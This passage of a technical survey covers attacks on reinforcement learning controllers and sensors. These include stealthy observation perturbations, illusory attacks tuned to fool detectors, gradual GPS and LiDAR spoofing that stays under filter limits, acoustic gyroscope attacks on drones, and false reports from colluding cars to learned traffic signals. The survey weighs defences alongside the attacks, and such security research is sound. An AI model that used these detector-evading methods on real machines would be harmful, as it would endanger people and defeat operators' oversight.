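If the attacker has the agent's weights, a calculated perturbation is clearly more effective than cruder interference. Tekgul and Marchal included random noise in their tests on three Atari games and found that it did not significantly lower the victim's score, even at a budget of 0.01, which was enough for nearly all of their calculated attacks.

When the attacker doesn't have the agent's weights, the results are mixed. Fan and colleagues compared their attack with noise in simulated driving and flying tasks. The table shows the average number of steps per episode, out of at most 300, in which the vehicle broke a safety rule, such as crossing a boundary or speeding. The perturbation budget is 0.1 throughout.

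| Task | No attack | Random noise | Attack without the weights | Attack with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.7 | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 |
| CarRun | 0.1 | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| DroneCircle | 0.0 | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 |
| DroneRun | 0.0 | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 |

Noise alone did considerable harm in every task, and in DroneRun it caused about twice as many violations as the black-box attack. The columns come from separate sets of 20 or 50 episodes, so small differences mean little, but the difference in DroneRun is large. The black-box attack beat every type of noise in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and budget, which included a fifth simulated environment. On a physical robot, noise never pushed the victim off its track.

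The comparison changed when Fan and colleagues attacked versions of the CarCircle victim that had trained with perturbed observations. Random noise caused between 0.1 and 15 violations per episode, compared with 48 for the ordinary victim in the same test. The calculated attack still caused 65 to 72. Engineers often add noise during training to help robots cope with imperfect sensors, so crude noise may work worse on a deployed robot than on a research agent.

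Random baselines have become more common. Andam and colleagues include one, as does *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which uses it to check whether noise alone can cause safety violations. Comparisons with jamming, replay or a pasted-in obstacle would be just as useful, because an attacker with the same access could use those instead.

### Changing an action at a chosen time

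Zhao and colleagues did find a use for their surrogate in what they call a time-bomb attack. The attacker perturbs a single observation to change the victim's action a certain number of steps later, and leaves the observations in between clean. Their example is an autonomous truck full of explosive fuel that crashes five seconds after the attack, giving the attacker time to get away.

Researchers computed the perturbations on a surrogate that had learned from a victim trained with one algorithm, then used them on victims trained with two others. The attack changed the victim's chosen action more often in Space Invaders than in Pong, and more often when the victim was trained with the simpler of the two algorithms. It often did little harm to the score.

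The budget was 0.3, or almost a third of the range from black to white. That is 30 times the largest budget in Tekgul and Marchal's Atari attack tests, and anyone watching the screen would probably notice it. The attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time against every agent in every game only with budgets above 0.7. A flash that strong could also change the course of the game, so the later action might have changed without any careful calculation. Changing an action is also easier than choosing the new one, and the change may not cause a crash if, for example, a truck brakes instead of turning.

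CopyCAT, an attack by Hussenot and colleagues that uses one prepared mask per action, is better evidence that calculated perturbations can control an agent precisely, at least when the attacker has the agent's weights. An attacker without the weights who wants one specific action and can make large changes may still do better by pasting in the scooter.

### Why small changes can still set off an alarm

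A perturbation can be too small to notice in any single observation and still produce an impossible sequence. Suppose the delivery robot reads its position ten times a second while driving at 1.7 metres per second, so each reading should be 17 centimetres past the last. An attacker shifts three readings in a row by 10 centimetres each, first back, then forward, then back. The robot now seems to jump 37 centimetres ahead and then roll 3 centimetres backwards, which a simple speed check would catch.

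Tekgul and Marchal's detector, the Action Distribution Divergence Detector or AD³, uses the victim's actions instead of its observations. It counts how often each action follows each other action. Suppose the delivery robot normally follows "straight" with "straight" 90 per cent of the time and with "left" or "right" 5 per cent each. Under attack, the shares become 60, 20 and 20 per cent. AD³ measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

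D = Σ p log(p/q),

where *p* is the normal share of each action and *q* is the current one. Here D is about 0.23. If the two sets of shares were identical, it would be zero.

For Pong, the detector learned the normal pattern from 12 unattacked games and set its alarm threshold with another 24. It ignored the first 400 steps of each game, while the counts were still unstable, and then compared the divergence over 200-step windows with the threshold. It caught all five attacks in Pong without a false alarm. In Freeway, it was perfect in 12 of 15 combinations of attack and victim. It was less effective in Breakout, where attacked games often ended before it had recorded enough actions.

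Tekgul and Marchal acknowledge that an attacker could avoid detection by attacking less often, though this would weaken the attack. Avoiding detection might be easy on a long drive. A half-hour drive at ten decisions a second contains 18,000 actions, and a three-second attack near the end directly affects about 30 of them. If AD³ kept counting from the start of the drive, those 30 would hardly change the totals.

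AD³ should react to crude interference much as it does to calculated perturbations, since it depends only on the resulting actions. Other detectors work much better against some attacks than others. Visual Foresight, an earlier method, predicts the current frame from previous frames and actions, then checks whether the policy would respond differently to the predicted and observed frames. If so, the victim acts on the prediction. In Tekgul and Marchal's test on Pong at a budget of 0.01, this fully protected the victim from the one-step attack. Against three universal patterns, the victim's average score still fell from 21 to between 0.7 and −21. A fixed pattern is also present in the earlier frames, so the prediction probably includes it.

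*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) considers replay and calculated perturbations against a power system controller. The perturbed data are statistically distinguishable from normal data, but they may jump less from one reading to the next than replayed data do, so which attack is harder to notice depends on what the operator checks.

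### Keeping the sequence believable

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, build the need to stay hidden into the attack itself. Let P be the probability distribution of everything the victim observes and does during a normal run, and Q the distribution during an attack. The attacker tries to lower the victim's reward as far as possible while keeping

KL(P ‖ Q) ≤ κ,

where KL is the same divergence as in AD³, applied to whole sequences, and κ is the largest difference the attacker dares to cause. When κ is zero, no statistical test on these sequences can do better than guessing. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this a perfect illusory attack.

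Suppose a robot can take a left or a right path, and the left one is open on one day in three and the right one on the others. An attacker who always reports the wrong path as open makes the left one seem open on two days in three, which the operator could notice. The attacker can instead lie every day the left path is open and on half the days the right one is. The reports then show each path open as often as usual, but they are wrong on two days in three. In the paper's example with these probabilities, the hidden attack cuts the victim's expected reward from 1 to 1/6, while the detectable one cuts it to 0.

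The team tested their attacks on four simulated control tasks with at most 17 numbers per observation. A detector trained on normal runs, with a false alarm rate of 3 per cent, caught ordinary calculated attacks almost every time but rarely caught the illusory ones. The ordinary attacks did more damage, but the illusory attacks were more effective once the team counted every detected attack as a failure.

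Counting detection against an attack makes sense if an alarm ruins the attacker's plan. But an operator would naturally respond to an alarm by stopping the robot, so crude, obvious tampering is enough for an attacker who only wants to prevent a delivery.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed ten people videos of two of the tasks. The participants usually found ordinary attacks suspicious, but accepted illusory attacks about as often as they accepted normal runs. With only ten people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

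### What an attacker needs in order to stay hidden

A perfect illusory attack does not require the victim's weights. The attacker chooses a false first observation and then generates each later one from the normal rules of the environment:

oₜ ~ p(· | oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

Here *p* is the probability of each next observation given the previous false observation and the victim's last action. In CartPole, the attacker could start with a mirror image of the pole. The victim would then balance a simulated pole while the real one fell over.

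The best-hidden attack requires an accurate simulator, a live view of the victim's actions and complete write access to its observations from the first step. The attacker replaces everything the victim observes with a false world rather than making a small perturbation, so the attack is similar to replay but more sophisticated.

The version that Franzmeyer and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning can work within a limited budget but needs more preparation. The attacker knows the environment's rules and can practise against the victim. The team also adjusted κ to the sensitivity of the detector in each task. A real attacker would have to find out how sensitive the operator's alarm is, and testing the alarm could set it off.

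Related attacks are no easier for an outsider. *CIVA* (2026) adapts the illusory attack to agents that act on images, by penalising perturbed frames that differ too much from a predicted one. It needs the victim's policy and action-value estimates, as well as a model that predicts frames. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows exactly how the system behaves but can't fully observe its current state.

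A black-box attacker could plausibly meet the requirements in a video game, because anyone who buys the game has an exact simulator. A feed of a few slowly changing numbers might also be manageable, because the attacker could learn its normal behaviour from recordings. To attack a robot on a street, they would have to predict pedestrians, traffic and changing light, and redraw the camera image ten or more times a second as the robot moved. If they controlled only the camera, the false scene would also have to agree with the robot's laser and wheel readings.

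Attackers can avoid much of this work by being quick. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a detector will catch someone who feeds an agent false data, even if the attack comes and goes. But the guarantee holds as detection time grows without limit. A delivery robot might cross a side street in five seconds, or 50 navigation decisions, while AD³ uses windows of 200. During the crossing, a false frame or a burst of noise could do its damage before the alarm went off, just as a calculated perturbation could.

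## Robots, vehicles and drones

Engineers use reinforcement learning to train controllers for a growing range of machines. *ASGARD* (2026) calls learned policies a leading approach to robotic control, citing their use in stabilising four-propeller drones, racing drones at championship level, and controlling legged robots on difficult ground. Most of the published machines belong to research laboratories, although Amazon's purchase of Rivr suggests that some of this work is moving towards commercial use. Commercial cars and drones have more often used a chain of separate programs to locate the vehicle, recognise obstacles, plan a route and steer. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) excluded vehicles steered by a single learned model from *SoK*, their review of attacks on vehicle sensors, because they considered such vehicles not ready for commercial use.

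Researchers have mostly tested physical sensor attacks on conventional software and have mostly tested attacks on reinforcement learning policies in simulators. But a learned policy often gets its position and speed estimates from conventional software, so a false signal that makes those estimates wrong can also affect the policy.

### What the equipment costs

Xu and colleagues compared the equipment that attackers used in 71 papers. The table includes LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses.

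| Sensor | False signal | Cost of equipment | Works from over 5 metres | Attacker must keep transmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | Radio | $100 to over $1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| LiDAR | Laser pulses | Over $1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Camera | Sticker | Under $100 | Yes | No |
| Camera | Projected light | Up to $1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Motion sensor | Sound | $100 to $1,000 | Yes | Yes |
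| Ultrasonic distance sensor | Ultrasound | Under $100 | No | Yes |

The cheapest satellite transmitter in the review cost $223, was the size of a pen and worked from 40 metres away. Professional signal simulators cost $20,000 to $50,000 and are the size of a server.

Most of these attacks are therefore cheap, but having a transmitter isn't enough to control the victim. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) cites experiments in which taking over a drone by spoofing was difficult because the attacker had to keep adjusting the signal in real time.

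### Counterfeit satellite signals

Many civilian satellite navigation signals are not authenticated, so a receiver may lock onto a stronger counterfeit. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) treats this as a fully black-box attack, since the attacker needs no access to the policy. It models the effect as a constant error in the drone's position.

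Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, studied a simulated drone with a navigation policy trained by reinforcement learning. Ten times a second, the policy receives a depth image, which gives the distance to whatever is in front of the drone, along with the distance *d* and direction θ of its target. The drone's software computes the last two from its estimated position *p*:

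d = ‖p(target) − p‖, θ = direction of (p(target) − p) − heading.

A false position changes both the distance *d* and the direction θ, but not the depth image. The drone can then fly into an obstacle that the image shows accurately, if the false distance and direction affect its action more than the image does. Jung and colleagues expect *d* and θ to have a large influence because they enter the network late, after it has condensed the image.

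An attacker who could set *p* to any value could search for one that makes the policy choose a collision course. That search requires the policy's parameters and the current depth image. It also doesn't account for sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of the machine's position and movement.

The autopilot software PX4, which is widely used on drones, does this with an extended Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next position from the drone's estimated movement, then corrects the prediction with the satellite reading. In simplified form,

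new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction),

where K is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much the filter trusts the reading. If the reading is too far from the prediction, PX4 ignores it, and a long series of such readings may count as a sign of spoofing. A sudden false jump of 20 metres would probably achieve nothing.

An attacker can move the drone's position estimate by shifting the signal in steps small enough to be accepted. Suppose K is 0.1, so that each reading moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the measured position, and the attacker shifts the signal by 3 metres. Ignoring the drone's own movement, the estimate has moved 30 centimetres after one reading and almost 2.9 metres after 30 readings, which take three seconds. The attacker can then shift the signal again.

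In a simulation of PX4, Jung and colleagues moved the estimated position by about 1 metre per second in this way. The filter rejects a reading only when its measure of disagreement exceeds 1, and the measure stayed below 0.2. The recorded drift of 0.00035 degrees of latitude in 35 seconds, or 39 metres, supports the speed of 1 metre per second, although the paper's latitude figures contradict each other and one would imply about 11 metres per second.

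In a second simulator, the team then fed the policy a position that drifted by 10 centimetres per decision. The obstacle was 100 metres away and the target 150 metres. The drone flew into the obstacle both when the target was straight behind it and when the target was 30 metres to the side. These are example flights, so we can't infer from them how often the attack would work. The autopilot and the policy ran in separate simulators, so we also don't know how the filter would react while the drone was changing course under attack.

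This attacker needs to know only the drone's true position, which they would have to measure continuously by radar or by sight. They don't need the policy's weights or the camera image. If the delivery robot's software treated satellite readings the way PX4 does, an attacker could move the robot's estimated position across a two-metre pavement in two seconds.

### Laser pulses into LiDAR

Lee and colleagues' Zurich robot found its position by matching laser scans to a map, so its LiDAR would be its weak point. An attacker can fire laser pulses that the sensor registers as reflections of its own. According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), early attacks could add a few hundred false points to a scan, but recent ones can falsify 99 per cent of the points within an 83-degree angle.

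In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used such pulses to corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position. Their attacker knows the route and the type of LiDAR but has no access to the vehicle's software or data. A single device stands beside the route. It contains a pulsed laser and a lens, and uses a camera and a motorised turntable to stay pointed at the passing sensor.

The software under attack compares each scan with earlier ones. It pairs up points that lie close together and works out which movement of the vehicle would best explain the differences. To avoid mistakes, it discards pairs that are too far apart. A false wall that stays at a fixed distance often does little harm in a street or a building, where there are plenty of real walls to match. Nagata and colleagues therefore moved the false wall back and forth, as fast as possible without the software discarding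 it:

(d(max) − d(min)) / t(cycle) × Δt ≤ M.

Here the two *d*s are the wall's greatest and smallest distances, t(cycle) is the time it takes to travel between them, Δt is the time between scans and M is the largest gap the software accepts. With a wall that moves between 1 and 50 metres, ten scans a second and a limit of 1 metre, one sweep must take at least 4.9 seconds. In simulation, the error did peak at about this speed, and when the team halved the limit, the most harmful speed halved too. Like the filter in PX4, this one blocks large jumps but accepts false readings that change slowly enough.

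Nagata and colleagues first added the false points to recorded drives, with the device at 100 places along each of three courses. They counted a trial as a success when the position error reached 3 metres. The moving wall succeeded in 87.2 per cent of trials on average, and a fixed one in 22.8 per cent. They cite an earlier finding that an error of 0.29 metres can be enough to take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road.

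They also fired lasers at a real LiDAR indoors, and nearly 100 per cent of trials succeeded against all three positioning programs. However, each trial was a fresh run of the software on recorded sensor data, with 100 runs per recording. The result shows that the laser can reliably corrupt such a recording, but not that 100 separate attacks would succeed. No vehicle used the false position to steer.

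Jamming is simpler than spoofing. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes lasers that fire much faster than the LiDAR and turn its readings into near-random noise. The attacker has little control over the result but can hide a pedestrian. Both methods work only while the attacker's laser is hitting the sensor, and *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) notes that the precise aim and timing that spoofing requires are hard to sustain against a moving machine. Newer LiDARs that vary the timing of their pulses or mark them with a signature may defeat the moving wall altogether, since the attacker has to know the sensor's scanning pattern.

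### Sound into motion sensors

Small electronic gyroscopes measure rotation with a tiny vibrating weight. A tone close to the weight's natural frequency can shake it and make the sensor report a rotation that isn't happening. The sensor takes far fewer readings per second than the tone has vibrations, so the readings trace a much slower wave, with the frequency

f(seen) = f(tone) − n × f(sampling),

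where *n* is the whole number that brings the result closest to zero. To a sensor that takes 1,000 readings a second, a tone of 20,001 hertz looks like a rocking movement once a second.

In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used this effect on drones that film and follow a person. The camera hangs in a gimbal, a motorised mount that turns to cancel any movement the gyroscope reports. When the tone makes the gyroscope report a false movement, the gimbal turns the camera away from the person. The attacker reverses the phase of the tone whenever the false movement would change direction, so the camera keeps drifting the same way. If an accomplice walks nearby, the tracking program may start following the accomplice instead.

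The attacker needs no access to the drone's camera feed or software. They practise on an identical gimbal beforehand, watch the drone and both people with their own sensors, and plan the tones using a surrogate of the tracking program. They update the plan four times a second, and each update takes about 0.13 seconds to compute. Unlike the camera interceptor in "How much time the attacker has", this attacker doesn't have to process a frame before the victim receives it.

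In simulation, the attack made the drone follow the wrong target in 75.0 per cent of trials and lose its target in another 18.6 per cent. It succeeded in 95.5 per cent of trials on a commercial drone, tested on the bench and in flight. For comparison, Li and colleagues simulated strong, gusty wind, which made one of the five trackers lose its target in 75 per cent of trials but never made any tracker switch targets in more than about 18 per cent. Pushing the camera toward the accomplice at a constant speed also worked clearly less well than planned tones. This is one of the few cases where a calculated signal, sent through a real sensor, does something that cruder interference can't easily do.

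The attack's main weakness is the equipment it needs. The most reliable version uses a vibrating device attached to the drone and an extra motion sensor on the gimbal, which the attacker might install by posing as a maintenance technician. Li and colleagues also tested a contactless version on the bench, and suggest that long-range ultrasound or lasers could replace the attached device.

The attack targeted a tracking program, not a reinforcement learning policy. A drone or walking robot balanced by such a policy depends on its gyroscope far more than a camera mount does, so a false rotation reading could make it fall, though steering it to a chosen place would probably be harder.

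### Patterns and objects in front of cameras

A printed pattern is cheap and needs no transmitter, but the attacker must choose one design before the robot arrives. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) tests how well a single design can work across different tasks and victim policies, which turn camera images into robot arm movements. Such policies often learn from demonstrations instead of rewards, but they repeatedly observe and act, as reinforcement learning agents do.

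The team places the patch on or near the object the robot is supposed to handle, so the patch's position determines which task it disrupts. They optimise one patch over several tasks that require different movements, then use it unchanged. In tests on four sets of tasks and five policies, with the robot reacting to each new image, the patch also disrupted policies that the team had not used to design it. An attacker could therefore prepare a patch on a publicly available policy and use it on another.

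Many robot arms carry a camera on the wrist, which views an adversarial patch from a new angle with every movement. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) describes flat patterns as much less effective under these conditions and replaces them with three-dimensional objects designed to mislead the policy from many angles.

The floor patch of Huang, Ye and colleagues remains the clearest result on a real wheeled robot, but it depended on sabotaged training.

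### Access through the robot's software

An attacker who gets into the robot's software avoids these problems of aim, angle and timing. Many robots use ROS, the Robot Operating System, whose programs exchange data by publishing messages under named topics. A camera program might publish images, and the policy's program would subscribe to them and publish a speed. If the system doesn't check who is publishing, any device that joins the network can publish messages too.

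*From bits to atoms*, a survey by Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives a hypothetical example of what such access could lead to. An unauthenticated publisher joins the robot's message network and sends a false speed command, which bypasses the policy and drives the motors past their safe limits.

The same access could allow an attack on the agent's observations. False camera images would arrive alongside the real ones unless the attacker blocked the camera's messages, and the policy might alternate between the two. The attack could still make sense where the motors accept only signed commands but the sensor messages are unsigned.

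Other software flaws give other kinds of access. Feng and colleagues also describe a compromised update service that could install altered policy weights, which would let the attacker control the policy itself and not just its input. Someone who intercepted the reports that Unitree's G1 robot sends to its manufacturer would gain limited read access but no write access. *ASGARD* considers an attacker who exploits a software flaw to corrupt a drone's action commands after the policy has chosen them, which a defence that only cleans up observations would miss.

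### An attack built from recordings of safe driving

Fan and colleagues ran the most detailed test on a real robot of a calculated observation attack that does not use the victim's weights. The attacker builds three models from 20 safe recordings and practice in a matching environment.

The dynamics model *f* learns from the recordings to predict the robot's next observation from its current observation and action. The surrogate π̂ is a policy that the attacker trains in the matching environment. The constraint ĉ is a network that scores observations by how dangerous they look. The attacker has no list of safety rules, so the network learns to give −1 to observations from the safe recordings and +1 to observations from the surrogate's practice. If the safe driver never comes close to the edge of the track and the surrogate often does, the edge gets a high score. Training runs for two rounds.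 In each round, the surrogate practises for 20 episodes, and the constraint then learns from the result.

At each step of the attack, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

ĉ( f( o, π̂(o + δ) ) ).

The surrogate receives the altered observation and picks an action, the dynamics model predicts where that action leads from the true observation, and the constraint scores how dangerous the result is. The attacker starts with no perturbation and improves it in 25 steps, each a twentieth of the budget. The victim receives only the final version. If it responds roughly as the surrogate does, it takes the dangerous action.

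Fan and colleagues tested whether the constraint mattered by training other constraints on shuffled labels, which made them useless for separating safe observations from risky ones. The test used the victim's gradients instead of the surrogate's. In the simulated CarCircle task, the real constraint led to 100.7 safety violations per episode and the shuffled ones to 52.8. In CarRun, the figures were 70.2 and 49.8, so any systematic disturbance of the policy would have caused much of the damage there.

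The attack can also make a car speed without lowering its reward much, so an operator who judged the car by its reward would hardly notice. In a driving simulator, the attack raised the number of speeding violations per episode from 0.01 to 11.93, while the reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7.

For the physical test, the team used a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Each drive started at the same place and lasted up to 300 steps. In the table, the cost is the share of those steps in which the robot broke its speed or turning limit, or had stopped driving because it left the track.

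| Condition, at a budget of 0.1 | Drives that left the track | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random noise | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Two simpler attacks using the surrogate | 10 of 25 | 31% and 35% |
| Full attack using the surrogate | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Full attack using the victim's gradients | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

Five drives with noise are a small sample. If noise sent the robot off the track in a third of drives, there would still be about a 13 per cent chance of five clean drives in a row. But at twice the budget, noise again failed in all nine drives, while the attack computed from the victim's gradients succeeded in all nine, so the calculation clearly mattered for this robot.

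The simpler attacks only try to change the surrogate's action, whether or not the change is dangerous. One of them did as well as the full attack when it had the victim's gradients, with a cost of 83.9 per cent, but its cost fell to 34.7 per cent without them, a much larger drop than the full attack's. Knowing which situations are dangerous seems to make up for part of what the attacker doesn't know about the victim.

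#### Recordings from another policy

Fan and colleagues tested how well recordings of one policy work for attacking another. They formed 11 pairs of separately trained policies for the same simulated task and used recordings of one to attack the other. At the median, these attacks caused 1.03 times as much cost as attacks based on the victim's own recordings, so the borrowed recordings were about as good. For one pair of policies in CarRun, the victims' own recordings had failed to produce a useful constraint. Swapping the recordings between them raised the violations from 4.9 to 102.4 for one policy and from 0 to 129.8 for the other.

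An attacker who can train their own safe policy could therefore attack without spying on the victim first. They would still need the same task, the same kind of robot and the same observation format. If the victim uses a camera encoder, as the wheeled robot does, the attacker would also need that encoder, because the 128 numbers from another encoder would have a different meaning.

#### Defences and their price

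Training the victim under attack helped only a little in CarCircle, and in DroneRun it raised violations from 65.6 to between 108 and 259 per episode.

A better method penalises the policy during training if a small change in the observation changes its action. The strongest version cut the violations from 96.8 to 0.8 in CarCircle, from 43.2 to 9.9 in DroneCircle and from 65.6 to 0 in DroneRun. However, the policies became less useful. In DroneRun, the reward without an attack was 553, compared with 1,137 for the ordinary policy, and another version performed so badly there that Fan and colleagues left it out of the results.

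Driving more slowly sacrificed less reward than ignoring small changes in the observations. Some CarRun policies had learned to keep a larger safety margin this way, and they lost 7 to 15 per cent of the reward. They broke no safety rules at attack budgets up to 0.10. At 0.20, they had 29 to 68 violations, compared with 257 for the ordinary policy. This suggests that engineers may gain more safety for the same loss of performance by adding a margin of error than by making a policy ignore small changes, though the team tested the slower policies in only one task.

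Fan and colleagues also tried adding noise or random behaviour to the recordings to spoil them before an attacker could use them. This usually weakened the attack in DroneCircle, but in DroneRun it made the attack up to 25 times as harmful. Spoiling the recordings also ruined them for honest users who wanted to train robots on them.

#### What the robot trial leaves open

The attacker in the robot trial was an intruder in the perception software who edited the encoded observation on the policy's workstation. They did not try to spoof the camera. They could also read all 130 numbers in the observation without noise or missing values.

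Since such an intruder could often send motor commands directly, the attack matters most where the perception software runs on a separate, less protected computer, or where someone checks the commands but not the observations. Even then, the attacker would face delays that the trial didn't include. No one has yet tested the defences against the attack on a physical robot.

### Sensor attacks on learned controllers in motion

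A full test of a sensor attack would send a false physical signal to a real machine's sensor, let a reinforcement learning policy act on the resulting reading, and let the machine move in response. Several experiments cover part of this.

In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on five drone sensors. For example, they gave the position readings an error that drifted by 1 to 20 metres and the gyroscope readings an error that swung by 1 to 90 degrees. An ordinary reinforcement learning policy crashed every time either of these sensors was attacked. Their own controller had learned to recognise attacks from the last 200 sets of readings. It completed 83 to 94 per cent of its missions, depending on the sensor, and never crashed in these tests.

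Protection against one sensor attack may not carry over to another. A policy trained with an older method, and only against false positions, completed no missions when the gyroscope was attacked, while the new controller completed 60 per cent. The team ran all of these flights in a simulator and used a software tool to feed it false readings.

In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) installed a reinforcement learning policy on a real drone and rover as an emergency controller, which takes over when a detector notices an attack. Each vehicle attempted 20 missions under attack, and recovery meant coming within 5 metres of the last waypoint. The drone recovered in 90 per cent of its missions and the rover in all of them, and neither crashed. But the team added the errors in software, between the sensor and the controller. They explained that earlier work on defences had done the same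 because physical false signals are hard to produce.

| Experiment | Real signal at the sensor | Policy trained by reinforcement learning | Machine that moved in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | No | Yes | Real robot |
| Jung and colleagues | No | Yes | Simulated drone |
| Dash and colleagues, *ARMOR* | No | Yes | Simulated drone |
| Dash and colleagues, *SpecGuard* | No | Yes, as emergency controller | Real drone and rover |
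| Li and colleagues | Yes | No | Real drone |
| Nagata and colleagues | Yes | No | None |

None of these experiments has a yes in both middle columns. The floor patch of Huang, Ye and colleagues comes closer, because a real camera filmed the printed patch and the robot drove accordingly, but the attacker had first tampered with the policy's training. The separate results make a successful attack on an ordinary learned controller plausible, but they don't show how often it would work, because the false signal has to survive everything between the sensor and the policy.

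### How sensor fusion changes the attack

Sensor fusion limits how an outside attacker can change the agent's observations. In Jung and colleagues' test, the attacker could feed PX4 any position but achieved only a drift of about a metre per second. Such a filter would mostly remove small errors that change at every step, while a steady error in one direction would build up. For an attacker with a transmitter, a slow, simple false signal is therefore more promising than the perturbations computed in most research on reinforcement learning. An intruder who edits the observation after fusion, as in Fan and colleagues' trial, doesn't face this limit.

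Sensor fusion can also spread an error. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, traces how false LiDAR data passes through the vehicle's software and leads to a wrong position or a collision. Several of these attacks work only if the LiDAR dominates the fusion, so a car that gives more weight to its cameras and wheel sensors might stay on the road under the same attack.

A second sensor isn't enough by itself. Two of the three positioning programs that Nagata and colleagues defeated already combined the LiDAR with a motion sensor. The team's defence used the motion sensor to check the LiDAR. It estimated the vehicle's direction and speed without the LiDAR, compared them with the LiDAR's estimates, and raised an alarm if they disagreed. In simulation, 96 per cent of the alarms were correct and the method caught 97 per cent of the attacks. During an attack, the vehicle navigated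 by its motion sensors alone, which works for a while but becomes less accurate with distance.

A policy that receives raw data from several sensors has to learn to compare them, and ordinary training does little to teach this. Without attacks, the depth image and the satellite position never contradict each other during training, so a policy like the one on Jung and colleagues' drone isn't trained to choose between them when they conflict. A separate check in front of the policy could catch the contradiction, provided the attacker can't falsify both sensors at once. *SpecGuard* considers only attacks on one sensor at a time, because falsifying more than one on a moving vehicle is hard.

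## Data feeds supplied by others

Some agents get their observations mainly from records that other people or programs send them. A traffic signal may count cars from the cars' own radio messages, and a trading program reads its prices from an exchange. Such a feed can be easier to reach than a sensor. An attacker who supplies part of the data doesn't have to aim a laser or get past sensor fusion, because the agent already accepts their messages. In other systems, many programs share one database, and a weakness in any program that can write to it may let an attacker alter what the others observe.

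Records in a data feed arrive exactly as the sender wrote them, whereas a printed sign loses fine detail to blur and distance. But the attacker can only send values that the feed's format allows. An attacker can report one car as ten cars but not as 1.004 cars, so the tiny changes assumed in the standard attack model are often impossible, while large ones are easy.

*(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (Meier, Holterbach and colleagues, 2019) examines attackers on data-driven networks by their privileges, from someone who has infected one computer to someone with the operator's access. For state feeds, the most important difference is whose records the attacker can change. A participant is a legitimate source of data who lies about themselves, while an insider can edit records about everyone. In the control engineers' table Γ, a participant has ones only in the entries that describe them,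 and an insider may have ones throughout.

### Cars that claim to be several cars

Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, simulated cars sending false reports to traffic signals on Monaco's road network, which has 30 junctions with signals. The signals were trained by reinforcement learning, and neighbouring signals exchange information. Each signal counts the cars on nearby roads by requesting reports of their presence. Most of the 493 cars report honestly, but a group of 30 may each report as any number of cars from 0 to 10. If four honest cars wait on one road and a single dishonest car on the other reports as ten, the signal counts ten against four and will probably give the dishonest car a green light.

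The liars don't know the signals' policy. Each one sees the time, the junction ahead, how many cars are approaching it and how many of those belong to the group, and can exchange messages with members nearby. They learn what to report by trial, through reinforcement learning of their own, with a reward that rises as the group's waiting time falls. Training took about 3,000 simulated runs. Qu and colleagues compared the result with some simple rules:

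| What each of the 30 cars reports | Their average travel time | Their average waiting time | Other cars' average waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car (honest) | 83.3 s | 15.3 s | 25.3 s |
| Always five cars | 72.5 s | 4.6 s | 34.5 s |
| A random number from 0 to 10 | 71.0 s | 3.1 s | 34.7 s |
| Always ten cars | 69.8 s | 2.0 s | 37.6 s |
| Whatever it has learned to report | 69.1 s | 1.2 s | 40.9 s |

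The learned attack saves each lying driver 14.2 seconds per trip, while always claiming to be ten cars saves 13.4 seconds without any training. Qu and colleagues estimate that 1,000 training runs would take at least a year on real roads. By that estimate, the drivers would spend three years learning to save another 0.8 seconds per trip. The researchers also suggest that operators update the signals' policy often, so that attackers have to start learning again. This might work against the learned attack, but not against drivers who always claim to be ten cars, because they don't need to learn anything.

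The other 463 cars took 16 seconds longer on average to complete their journeys, so in total they lost almost 18 seconds for every second gained by the cars that sent false data. The effect on the other cars varied a lot between runs, and in one of the five they arrived slightly earlier than usual.

#### Why the gain shrinks in larger groups

Qu and colleagues found that each liar gains less as the group grows. They point out that members compete when they approach the same junction from different directions, since the signal can't give all of them a green light. Their detailed results suggest another reason:

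| Cars in the group | Travel time saved per car | Waiting time if honest | Waiting time when lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.0 s | 20.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 10 | 18.5 s | 18.8 s | 0.2 s |
| 15 | 17.4 s | 18.3 s | 1.0 s |
| 20 | 13.1 s | 14.2 s | 1.1 s |
| 25 | 13.2 s | 15.2 s | 1.9 s |
| 30 | 13.9 s | 14.8 s | 0.9 s |

Liars hardly wait in any of the groups. The savings fall as the groups get larger, mostly because the cars that joined the larger groups had routes with less waiting in the first place. The test used only one random selection of cars, and another selection might show no decline.

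Green time is limited, so as more cars claim to be ten, they must eventually compete with each other for it. If all 493 cars did this, the proportions at each signal would be the same as before and the advantage would probably disappear. But 30 cars out of 493 seem to be too few for this competition to have a visible effect.

#### What certificates would prevent

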